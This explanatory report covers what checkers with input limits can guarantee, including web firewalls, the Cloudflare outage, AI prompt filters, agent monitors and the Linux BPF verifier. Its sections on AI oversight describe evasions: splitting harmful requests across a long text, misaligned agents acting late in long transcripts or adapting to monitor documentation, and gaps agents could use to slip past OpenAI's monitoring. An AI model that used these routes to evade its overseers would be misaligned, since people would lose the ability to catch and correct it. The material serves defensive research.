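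Customers can also misunderstand what the firewall can measure. On AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, a customer asked why the firewall had blocked a 950 KB request when the rule was meant to block only those above 20 MB. The firewall could read at most 64 KB, and the customer had chosen "Match", so the rule applied to every body over 64 KB.

Cloudflare marks a shortened request body as truncated and records its full size. The mark means that the check was incomplete, and customers can write a rule that acts on it. Without such a rule, the firewall fails open and forwards any request that passes the other checks.

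### Switching off body inspection

Some administrators turn off request body inspection entirely, usually because of performance problems. Azure's firewall then still checks headers, cookies and the requested address. ModSecurity has a similar setting, but in version 3 that setting disabled far more than the body checks.

The OWASP Core Rule Set team's *Disabling Request Body Access in ModSecurity 3 Leads to Complete Bypass*, published in early 2021, reports that ModSecurity 3 skipped all phase 2 rules when an administrator switched off access to the request body. ModSecurity runs phase 1 rules when the headers have arrived and phase 2 rules after the body, but many phase 2 rules check only the headers. Skipping the phase removed about 80% of the rules in Core Rule Set 3.3 and over 99% of those in Trustwave's commercial set, without any warning.

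The loss was even greater for users of the Core Rule Set, which waits until the end of phase 2 to decide whether to block a request, so the firewall did not block even the attacks that phase 1 rules detected. The setting did not save much memory either, because version 3 still loaded the body.

An outsider could not trigger this fault, and most installations left body access on. The team advised administrators who had turned it off to turn it back on or return to ModSecurity 2, which did not have the problem. It also prepared a release that moved dozens of header rules to phase 1 and let the firewall block requests in that phase.

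The team held back the release after discovering a side effect. Many administrators had switched ModSecurity off for part of a site, but in a common configuration this took effect only from phase 2, so the rules moved to phase 1 would still run on that part and fill the logs with false alarms. Testers also found that the module connecting ModSecurity 3 to the NGINX web server let requests continue after the firewall had tried to block them in phase 1.

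### The React flaw

In December 2025, firewall providers had to respond within days to a flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. The flaw was in React Server Components, which run part of a site's React code on the server. According to React (2025), an attacker could run any code on a vulnerable server by sending it one malicious request, without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

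Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November. The React team had a fix by 1 December and began working with hosting providers on temporary protection. It published the fix and disclosed the flaw on 3 December. Cloudflare (2025) had rules blocking the attack by 17:00 GMT on 2 December and saw no attempts to exploit the flaw before the announcement. Fastly, another company that carries web traffic, released a rule the same day. Fastly's *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default* (2025) announced that the rule now blocked attacks for all customers of its main firewall unless they switched it off.

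The first rules were not enough. On 4 December, a Microsoft employee writing as yuvalpery (2025) promised in *Protect against React RSC CVE-2025-55182 with Azure Web Application Firewall (WAF)* to update the suggested rules as new forms of the attack appeared. By 8 December the post had reached version 6.0. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists extra rules against attempts to bypass the original one.

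Better rules could not help if the firewall never inspected the harmful part of a request. Next.js, a popular React framework, accepts request bodies of up to 1 MB by default, while Cloudflare inspected at most 128 KB for Enterprise customers and less on other plans. On 5 December, Cloudflare therefore began increasing the amount of the body it held in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

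According to Cloudflare (2025), the company was introducing the larger buffer gradually when engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support it. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They made this second change through a system that updates every server in the network within seconds.

The tool used a rule in one set to run another set, which contained the test rules. To disable it, the engineers used an emergency switch that they had often used on other rules, but never on one that ran another set. The servers correctly skipped the test rules, then tried to read their results, which did not exist. In the older version of Cloudflare's software, a bug that had been there for years turned this into an error that made the servers reject requests.

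The failure involved no attacker and lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers who used both the older software and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and nearly every request to their sites returned an error page.

The larger buffer did not itself cause the outage. Cloudflare was enlarging it in stages, and might have caught a fault in it before most customers were affected. The engineers used a faster, network-wide route for another change that looked harmless, even though a similar update had caused a longer outage on 18 November. Cloudflare had not finished installing the safeguards it planned after that incident. The 2019 outage had also followed an update sent to the whole network within seconds.

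On the affected sites, the firewall had in effect failed closed. Cloudflare now plans to make more of its systems fail open. If a configuration file is faulty, they will go back to a working version or let traffic through without scoring it for signs of attack. Most sites would probably prefer that to an outage, but in the week of the React flaw, 25 minutes of unchecked traffic could have let an attacker take over an unpatched server. Cloudflare says some services will probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed, which makes sense because the harm from each kind of failure differs so much between sites.

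### Why Cloudflare lowered the limit again

The higher limit also caused a surge in false positives, which are harmless requests that the firewall mistakes for attacks. Cloudflare reversed the change for paying customers, who can still ask for the 1 MB limit. Free customers kept the higher limit because their false positives had not increased. They use a different set of rules, which may explain the difference.

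Cloudflare's original announcement, *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025), helps to explain the surge. Every firewall rule would read up to 1 MB, including rules that had previously searched only the first 8 or 128 KB. Suppose that one in a thousand 8 KB stretches of harmless text triggers a rule. The firewall would then wrongly flag 0.1% of long uploads with an 8 KB limit, about 1.6% with a 128 KB limit (16 stretches), and about 12% with a 1 MB limit (128 stretches). The real rates are unknown, but administrators who raise a limit have to retest their existing rules on longer requests, which is hard to do during an emergency.

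Cloudflare might have avoided most of the false positives by letting only the React rules read the full megabyte. But it would still have needed the larger buffer, so it would still have had to deal with the incompatible test tool.

AWS had raised its limits more cautiously the year before, doubling the default for several services from 8 to 16 KB and letting customers choose up to 64 KB (AWS, 2024). Customers could therefore try the larger increases on their own traffic first, though AWS charges extra for inspecting bodies above the default. Even 64 KB is only a sixteenth of the largest request Next.js accepts by default.

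React and AWS both told site owners to install the fix whatever protection their provider offered. The fix works on requests of any length. The security company Miggo also recommended that Cloudflare's paying customers ask for the 1 MB limit to better protect against firewall bypasses.

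## Filters and monitors for AI systems

Companies that run language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, put checks around them, much as website owners put a firewall in front of a server. Some checks read each prompt and answer, while others follow what an AI system does over hours of work. These checks' limits are usually measured in tokens. The most restricted firewalls read only 8 KB of a web request, which is roughly 2,000 tokens by Google Cloud's estimate of about four characters per token.

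### One answer or a whole task

A *filter* checks a single prompt or answer. The application sends the user's prompt through the filter before the model receives it, and the model's answer before the user sees it.

An AI *agent* is a model that can act, for example by running commands or editing files, and it may take hundreds of steps without a person intervening. A *monitor*, usually another language model, reads the record of the agent's actions, called a transcript or trajectory, and flags anything suspicious for people to examine.

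A filter has to be quick because somebody is waiting for it. A monitor often reviews actions after the agent has taken them, which allows more time, but it has far more to process. It also needs context, because copying a file may be harmless or not depending on what the agent did an hour earlier. A filter that checks only the copying can't determine which it is.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a practical reason for monitoring whole tasks. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories, among other changes, before restoring limited access.

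### How Model Armor came to report skipped text

Model Armor, a Google Cloud service introduced in February 2025, filters prompts and answers for any language model. One of its filters checks for *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in a document or web page to make a model do something its user did not ask for) and *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to override a model's safety training).

In mid-2025, according to Google Cloud, this filter had a limit of 2,000 tokens. Detection was less accurate on longer text, but the service returned no error. An application therefore received the same kind of result for a 20-page report as for a one-line question, with no sign that the filter had been less reliable on the report.

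Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record that on 28 July 2025 the filter's limit rose to 10,000 tokens. The service also began to return a separate result, SKIP_DETECTION, when text exceeded the limit and the filter had found nothing, which showed that the check was incomplete. If the filter did find something malicious in text over the limit, it still reported a match.

| Period | Limit of the prompt-injection filter | Result for longer text with no match |
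|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 2,000 tokens | No error, reduced accuracy |
| From 28 July 2025 | 10,000 tokens | SKIP_DETECTION |
| Earlier in 2026 | 10,000 tokens | EXECUTION_SKIPPED |
| Current documentation | 65,536 tokens | EXECUTION_SKIPPED, with the reason |

The 2025 release notes list no limit above 10,000 for this filter, and Google Cloud still gave that figure earlier in 2026, so the increase to 65,536 came after that. The new limit is roughly 42,000 words of English.

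Model Armor also skips files above 4 MB and checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text. A 4 MB plain text file holds about a million tokens, so plain text would exceed the token limit long before it reached the file limit. The token limit does not apply to text that the service screens as it streams in, but a filter working this way may still judge each stretch using only part of the earlier text.

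Model Armor can also return EXECUTION_SKIPPED when a filter has found a match. Customers can write exclusion rules, which are exceptions for text that a filter would otherwise flag by mistake, but the service applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a filter finds a match in a longer text and no rule excuses it in that first part, the service returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED because a rule might have applied further on. An accompanying message distinguishes this case from an ordinary overrun. An application that treats EXECUTION_SKIPPED as "nothing found" would miss the match, and one that blocks only confirmed matches would let the text through.

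Some software asks the user to decide when a check reaches its limit. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped enforcing its rules against risky actions once the number of commands exceeded a fixed limit, and asked the user for permission instead. Anthropic fixed the flaw in April 2026.

### Splitting long text into pieces

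A filter with a small input limit can still cover a long text if the application splits it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small open models that label text "benign" or "malicious". They read at most 512 tokens at once, about a page of English. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the pieces in parallel.

Splitting a 5,120-token prompt into ten pieces of 512 tokens lets the filter examine every token. If the filter processes the pieces in parallel, the user waits hardly longer than for one piece. An attack that fits on one page can then no longer avoid examination by being placed beyond the filter's length limit.

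But the filter judges each piece separately, so a sentence that crosses a boundary is split into two fragments that may each look harmless. The application can reduce this problem by overlapping the pieces. If each piece repeats the last 128 tokens of the previous one, every passage of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. The same prompt then takes 13 pieces instead of ten, which increases the work by 30%.

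Overlap between pieces doesn't help when meaning depends on passages that are far apart. Suppose someone writes on page one of a letter that "the Tuesday client" means Mrs Lee, and on page nine asks to cancel the Tuesday client's order. Neither page alone shows that the order is Mrs Lee's. Larger pieces help only when both passages fall in the same one.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the company's own filters by splitting a harmful request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text and having the model reassemble it. Anthropic's earlier system also judged answers without the prompts that led to them, so it could miss an answer in coded language that only the prompt explained.

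Disguising questions to get them past the filter also made the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% when the researchers disguised the questions in two of these ways. Cunningham and colleagues were only partly reassured, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that others could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

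The remedy was a single classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) that reads the prompt first and then, with the prompt still in view, follows the answer as it is being written. People paid to attack the new system found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. At the old rate, they would have found about four. The rate fell, as expected, but two cases are too few to estimate the size of the improvement.

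Splitting also multiplies false alarms, as raising the limit did for Cloudflare's firewall, because the filter can wrongly flag any of the pieces.

### A cheap check on everything and a costly one on the rest

Anthropic's filter needed about 50% more compute when it read the prompt and answer together. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a check that takes little compute runs on everything and a more demanding check runs only on what the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, which used a quick test to discard most of the image before running slower ones.

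Designers can set the first stage to flag anything faintly suspicious, because it only sends an exchange on for a closer look. A false alarm on harmless text uses some computing time but does not bother the user.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the large classifier on everything, the first stage used about 33% as much compute and the second about 10%, for a total of 43%. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so the next reduction had to come from there.

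The researchers replaced it with a *linear probe*. A language model internally represents each token it processes as long lists of numbers. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. This adds little computation because the model has already produced the numbers. The researchers estimate that, for one mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

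Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's first published version had refused 0.38%.

The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the earlier one.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
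|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer judged separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the second system. Part of that saving comes from more efficient classifiers rather than the cascade. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the cascade's second stage would by itself cut that stage's compute by a factor of about 18.

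They describe the last system as the most robust of the four, but the testing can't show that it protects better than the third. The testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and at the third system's rate they would have found 1.7. The testing also gives no sign that the large saving weakened the protection.

The cascade's probe checks all traffic, but the more careful classifier checks only the 5.5% that the probe sends on. Anything the probe scores as harmless goes through without a second check. The saving in compute depends on most traffic being scored as harmless. If the probe sent on half of the traffic, the second stage would need about nine times as much compute, so an operator needs spare capacity or a rule for handling a growing queue.

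### Sampling and later review

An operator can also spend a fixed budget on reading a random sample of transcripts closely. This works well for finding out what agents commonly do, but it is a poor way to catch a single harmful act, since the chance of catching it is at most the share of transcripts sampled. Sampling is also useful inside a cascade. If the more compute-intensive classifier also checks a few randomly chosen exchanges that the probe let through, the operator can estimate how much the probe misses.

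A monitor has more time when it reviews an agent's actions after the fact. Nobody is waiting for the result, so transcripts can queue until computers are free, and the monitor can judge each action in light of what followed. But the agent has already acted. A reviewer who finds the next morning that the agent made a bad change to a file can often restore the file, but can't recall data that has left the company.

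Operators can combine these methods with different kinds of reviewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a 2023 proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues to use trusted weak models, untrusted strong models, and people, who are trustworthy but expensive. When the work was divided well among them, the combination did much better than any one of them alone.

### Accuracy on long transcripts

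A monitor that can accept a whole transcript may still miss more when the transcript is long. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) reported that leading models, used as monitors, overlooked dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. In one test, models including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 had to identify when a coding agent had done something subtly dangerous.

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used any above 100,000. A company could therefore choose a monitor that scored well on short transcripts and then use it on ones five times as long. *Classifier Context Rot* warns that evaluations on short transcripts may understate how many dangerous actions a monitor misses. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also evade the monitor by waiting until late in a session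 to act.

Malware that outwaits a sandbox gains in a similar way. A sandbox records nothing after its time limit, but the monitor reads the whole transcript and returns a normal verdict, so the operator has no sign that the verdict deserves less trust. Model Armor's filter had the same fault in mid-2025.

Training on long transcripts helped a little in Martin and Roger's tests. They thought this was mostly because a model could learn to spot commands that looked out of place in their task, and they did not expect the gain to carry over to real use.

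Models are also worse at explaining ordinary failures in long records. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested how well they could identify the critical step at which an agent's task went wrong. Existing methods were right 35 to 50% of the time on short trajectories and less than 15% of the time on long ones. The paper's own method, which ties each suspected error to evidence and filters the candidates, was right more than 20% of the time on the longest ones, compared with about 14% for the best alternative. Accuracy falls partly because a longer record has more steps to choose from. That difficulty does not apply in the same way to a monitor that only has to decide whether anything is wrong.

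The effect varies between models. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested seven monitors, two of which fell from near-perfect accuracy on two-turn conversations to barely above chance at 64 turns. An operator therefore has to measure the decline for the model it uses, at the conversation lengths it expects.

Cutting the transcript into shorter pieces would avoid very long inputs, but the monitor could again miss meaning spread across pieces. A monitor can instead keep a running record of what looked suspicious. Xu cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over a series of proposed code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that were shown more history. Adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. These results suggest that what a monitor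 keeps track of can matter more than how much history it reads.

### What a transcript does not contain

Some failures leave no trace in a transcript of any length. If a shop's AI assistant gives a customer another customer's delivery address, the transcript shows a plausible address, just as it would if the address were correct. Xu tested nine models on cases built to be indistinguishable in this way, and all nine scored at chance, which is the best possible result on such cases.

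More surprisingly, the nine models averaged 60.9% on leaks that were easy to see, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Guessing would score 50%, and a 20-line program caught every one of these leaks. In a comparison of prompts, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. That instruction adds a few tokens, so an operator should probably try it before paying for a larger budget.

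The monitor needs other evidence to detect the hidden leaks. In one test, all six models scored 100% when given the customer's true details and a rule for comparing them. Without such a record, the operator can rerun the request with other customers' data changed and compare the answers. Monitors given this second run averaged 90%, but each check requires an extra run.

### Inputs that make a model reason longer

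Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each token of it takes computing time. The number of tokens depends on the input. *OverThink* (2025) measured the effect of planting distracting material in the text a model reads. OpenAI's o3-mini used 4 to 35 times as many reasoning tokens as usual, and GPT-5 used 5 to 20 times as many. The answers stayed largely the same, so a user who saw only the answers would probably not notice, but the operator could see the increase in the token count.

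Two coding agents differed in susceptibility. OpenCode's token use grew considerably, while Claude Code's barely changed in most of the tests with planted files.

*OverThink* tested models on ordinary tasks rather than monitoring, but a monitor also reads text that other people wrote, so its operator has reason to expect similar behaviour. If one transcript in a hundred made the monitor reason 35 times as long, its total reasoning would rise by about a third. If every transcript did, a monitor that could normally review 3,500 transcripts a day could review only 100. The slowdown would be smaller for very long transcripts, because reading them is much of the work.

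The obvious defence is to cap the model's reasoning. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025), designed to stop models wasting effort on easy questions, estimates a question's difficulty and sets a limit based on the length of successful answers to similarly difficult questions. When the model reaches the limit, the method forces it to answer.

Forcing a model to answer when it reaches a cap suits questions with a known form of answer, and it strictly limits how much work the model does. But a monitor's forced "not suspicious" would look the same as the result of a completed review, like ClamAV's "OK" for an archive it had only partly scanned. A monitor with such a cap therefore also needs a verdict that marks the review as unfinished.

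### How much of its agents' work OpenAI monitors

OpenAI monitors the agents that its own staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This cascade has more stages than Anthropic's.

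OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, so the model may take many actions before anyone uses it. The capability threshold focuses monitoring on the models whose failures could do the most harm, but the statement does not commit OpenAI to monitoring weaker ones.

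Monitoring coverage had been lower in the summer. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent three weeks at OpenAI examining its monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 75 to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. Reinforcement learning runs were not covered when the review began.

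These figures describe what the monitor was set up to receive, not how often it recognised a problem. At the lower estimate, a quarter of the traffic never reached the monitor, so it could not have caught problems there however accurate it was. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) also reports several gaps that an agent could have used to avoid or subvert the monitoring. OpenAI told Rein and Kaufman that it had fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards.

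Wider monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic's first published filter added about as much, 23%. If the earlier system in the table above also added 23%, the version with a probe would add less than 1%. OpenAI's overhead might not fall as far, because its monitors have to follow long tasks, while Anthropic's filter judges one exchange at a time.

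## What a checker with a limit can guarantee

An "accepted" result means something different in each case so far. The table compares them and adds the Linux kernel's BPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run in the core of the operating system.

| Checker | What has a limit | How outsiders know the limit | What happens at the limit | What acceptance still guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
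| ClamAV, default settings | Bytes, layers, files and seconds | Manual and source code | Reports "OK" | No match in the part it scanned |
| urllib3 | Decompression steps | Source code | Raises an error | The response took at most five steps to unpack |
| PHP's pattern search | Backtracking and nesting | Documentation | Returns `false`, which a simple test confuses with "no match" | Nothing, unless the program tests for `false` |
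| Malware sandboxes | Running time | Measurement with a harmless test program | Stop the program and judge the log | Nothing suspicious in one run of that length |
| AWS WAF, default handling | Bytes of the request body | Documentation | Searches only the first part | No match in the first part |
| Azure's firewall, default limits in prevention mode | Bytes of the request body | Documentation | Blocks the request | No match anywhere in the body |
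| Model Armor's prompt-injection filter | Tokens | Documentation | Returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED | A "no match" result covers the whole text |
| Monitors of AI agents | Tokens, reasoning and the share of traffic they receive | Partly from published tests | Miss more, or never receive the transcript | No alarm on the transcripts they read |
| BPF verifier | Instructions explored | Documentation | Refuses the program | The program passed the safety checks on every path |

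With these settings, urllib3, Azure's firewall and the BPF verifier refuse whatever they cannot finish.

### Files, running programs and agents

A file stays the same while a checker reads it. A slower check can later read whatever the first one left unread.

A sandbox records one run of a program, on one machine and one date. Code that did not run then might run on another day or if a server replies differently.

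An AI agent can also react to the checking during a task. Malware writers learn about a limit between submissions, but an agent might find the monitor's documentation while it works, or notice which of its earlier actions drew a response, and then change its behavior. Rerunning the task with a higher limit may not reveal what the first check missed, because the agent may act differently the second time.

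### No checker is right about every program

No fixed run time is long enough to guarantee that a sandbox will reveal whether a program is harmful. Evans explains why in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017). A checker that simulates a program for a million steps cannot tell whether the program would have stopped at step 1,000,001, and any other limit has the same problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

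Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved a similar result for viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. If a perfect virus detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects a file if it doesn't. The detector would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

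The proof still applies to a detector with a time limit, but the limit can determine which mistake the detector makes. Suppose the detector runs out of time on Cohen's program. If it fails closed, it labels the program a virus, and the program then does nothing, so the label is a false alarm. If it fails open, it passes the program, which then infects a file.

Evans reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, which starts from a program that runs any given program on a temporary copy of the file system, so that it cannot infect anything permanently, and then infects a real file. The combined program is a virus only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve Turing's problem.

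*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends these results to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. The theorem does not apply to questions about a file's contents. A checker that has time to read a file can always determine whether it is larger than 100 MB or contains a particular string of bytes.

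These proofs don't rule out a detector that is right nearly all the time, as Evans points out, even though any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some input. The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that has run for more steps than there are states must have repeated one and will never stop. But 16 KB of memory has 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so running a program for that many steps is impossible in practice.

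A limit makes the check finish, but a pass then shows only that the checker found nothing harmful within the limit, not that the program is harmless. That can still be useful. Cohen considered a system that raises an alarm when a program makes unusually many dangerous requests, and warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that stays below it. Such a virus would have to spread more slowly, so the threshold can limit how fast an undetected virus spreads, even though it cannot guarantee that the system is free of viruses.

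### Why failing closed keeps a checker sound

A *sound checker* accepts an item only if the item has the required property, but it may reject good items. Suppose a publisher wants no phone numbers in its documents and employs a reader who reads at most 100 pages of each. The reader fails closed by rejecting any longer document.

1. The reader accepts a document only after reading every page and finding no phone number.
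2. If the reader recognises every phone number, a document that passes this test contains none.
3. The reader refuses every document of more than 100 pages, so none of them gets through unread.
4. Every accepted document is therefore free of phone numbers.

The argument holds even if the limit is public. An author who knows the limit can put a phone number in a document within the limit, where the checker will find it, or in a longer document, which the checker will refuse.

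If the reader fails open, the third step no longer holds. An author can put a phone number on page 101 and the reader will accept the document, so acceptance guarantees nothing about pages after the hundredth. Keeping the limit secret would help only until somebody worked it out, as researchers did for 32 malware sandboxes.

Failing closed preserves a guarantee only if the completed check provides one. If ClamAV refused every file it could not finish scanning, the files it accepted would match none of its signatures, but they could still contain new malware that no signature covers. The checker must also read the item the same way as the program that will use it. Windows can open Gootloader's malformed archives but some scanners cannot, so the archives get past them.

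Some properties are also hard to define. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker the user chose to install. A sound checker needs a precise rule, and people may disagree about whether the rule describes the harm they want to prevent.

### What failing closed costs

A reader with a limit of zero pages would refuse every document and still be sound. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) came close to recommending this for computers when it concluded that the only policy then known to be safe was isolation, in which users share nothing. Soundness must therefore be weighed against the number of good items a checker refuses, such as harmless programs still running when a sandbox reaches its time limit.

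A checker that fails closed, refusing any item it can't finish checking, can still be exhausted, because a hostile item can use up the whole time limit before the checker refuses it. Software that validates signed internet address records (DNSSEC) has the same problem.

A time limit measured in seconds is especially easy to exploit, because a busy machine gets less checking done in a second. An attacker can overload the checker so that it rejects legitimate items it would normally finish checking in time. A checker that limits the number of steps instead reaches the same verdict on a busy machine as on an idle one, although it may take longer.

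Failing closed works best when the submitter can change the item and try again, as programmers usually can when the BPF verifier rejects their code.

### The Linux kernel's BPF verifier

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a faulty program inside it can crash the whole machine. Linux still lets users load small programs into the kernel through a system called eBPF, or BPF for short, for example to filter network traffic. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), eBPF first appeared in Linux 3.18, released in December 2014. The kernel checks each program as it loads, then translates it into machine code so that it runs fast.

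*SafeBPF* (2024) describes the verifier's two passes. The first rejects programs that are too large or contain unreachable instructions, unbounded loops or jumps outside the program. The second simulates the program and tracks what kind of value is in each register, a storage slot in the processor. For instance, if a program adds two memory addresses, the verifier treats the result as an ordinary number and rejects any later instruction that uses it as an address.

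The verifier follows every path through the program and accepts the program only if each instruction is safe on all of them. Rice's theorem rules out deciding exactly which programs are safe, so the verifier accepts those it can prove safe within its limits and rejects the rest.

The main limits are public. According to eBPF Docs, a reference site for developers, a program could have about 4,000 instructions before kernel version 5.2, and the verifier would explore up to about 128,000 while checking it. Version 5.2 raised both limits to one million. But users without special privileges still can't load programs longer than 4,096 instructions, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

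The two numbers differ because the verifier may have to examine the same instruction many times. A program with no branches needs one examination per instruction, so it can be a million instructions long. But each yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths, so 20 decisions in a row can produce 2<sup>20</sup> paths, just over a million. The verifier saves work by abandoning a path when it reaches a state it has already found to be safe, but a fairly short program can still use up the allowance.

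The Linux kernel's *BPF Design Q&A* lists further limits, including those on successive branches, nested function calls and stored states. According to the document, the only way to know whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. The developers promise that future kernels will accept every program that earlier ones accepted, so they can raise the limits, but lowering them could break that promise.

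An attacker gains little from knowing these limits, since the kernel rejects any program that exceeds them. Complaints come mostly from programmers whose safe code it rejects. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to restructure a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache that runs inside the kernel, had to split their code into seven linked programs. The limit has since risen, but the developers of Cilium, a networking project, still regularly adjust their code to get it past the verifier.

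These 72 cases don't measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs, because the researchers looked only for changes that resolved verifier problems. But in 45 of the cases, developers had to work around something other than the size limits, and a higher instruction limit would probably not have helped in most of those.

The verifier sometimes rejects a program because of an unsafe instruction on a path that can never occur. For example, a programmer may test for an error twice, and the verifier may not detect that the second test can't fail if the first one passed. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) proposes a quick test that recognises such paths. The modified verifier accepted five safe programs that the standard one had rejected. It gave the same verdicts on 5,563 existing test configurations, including 1,514 in which it was supposed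 to reject the program. It also explored the same number of instructions on the kernel's own tests, so better reasoning can reduce false rejections without a larger budget.

Programmers also find rejections hard to fix. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the error message identifies the instruction where verification stopped, but the program may have lost the information that proved it safe much earlier. The programmer has to work backwards through a log to find where. The verifier rejected one correct program only because its author had compiled it without optimisation, which made the compiler store a memory address in a way the verifier could not follow.

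The guarantee holds only if the verifier's code is correct. A bug could let through even a short unsafe program, so *SafeBPF* adds hardware-based protection as a second defence.

### Making the submitter prove that code is safe

The verifier has to work out for itself why a program is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed leaving that work to whoever submits the program. In their method, *proof-carrying code*, the kernel publishes its safety rules, and the submitter attaches a formal proof that the program obeys them. The kernel only has to check the proof, which is often much faster than finding one.

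*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the example of a short program that adds up the numbers in a list. The programmer supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that should be true at the start of every round of the program's loop. Here it is roughly that one register holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. The proof has to show that the statement is true when the loop begins, and that if it is true before a round, it is still true afterwards. Such a proof covers lists of every length, whereas a checker that simulated each round would need more time for a longer list and would eventually have to stop.

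The submitter and the host each compute a logical formula from the program and its invariants. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the safety rules. The submitter finds a proof, and the host checks that it proves the formula. Necula's system requires an invariant at every point to which a loop can return, so it computes the formula in one pass through the program.

An attacker gains nothing by altering the program or its proof. In most cases the proof is no longer valid for the program, and the host rejects the program. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is also safe. The host must trust its safety rules and its proof checker, which is much simpler than a program that finds proofs, but it does not need to trust the submitter.

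The host still needs limits, since an attacker could submit an enormous proof. But it can check the proof's size before verifying it and refuse one that is too long. Proof-carrying code does not get around Rice's theorem, because the host will refuse a safe program if nobody can find a proof for it. According to Schneider, programmers originally had to write the proofs by hand, but compilers could soon produce them automatically for some kinds of rules.

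Linux developers have been trying to add proofs to the BPF verifier without replacing it. *Keel* (2026) gives an example of the problem they want to solve. A program has 800 bytes of space. It writes one record there, then a second in whatever space is left, so together the records can never exceed 800 bytes. But the verifier tracks the range of each value separately. It allows for either record taking up to 800 bytes, without accounting for the fact that a larger first record leaves less room for the second, so it rejects the program even though it is safe.

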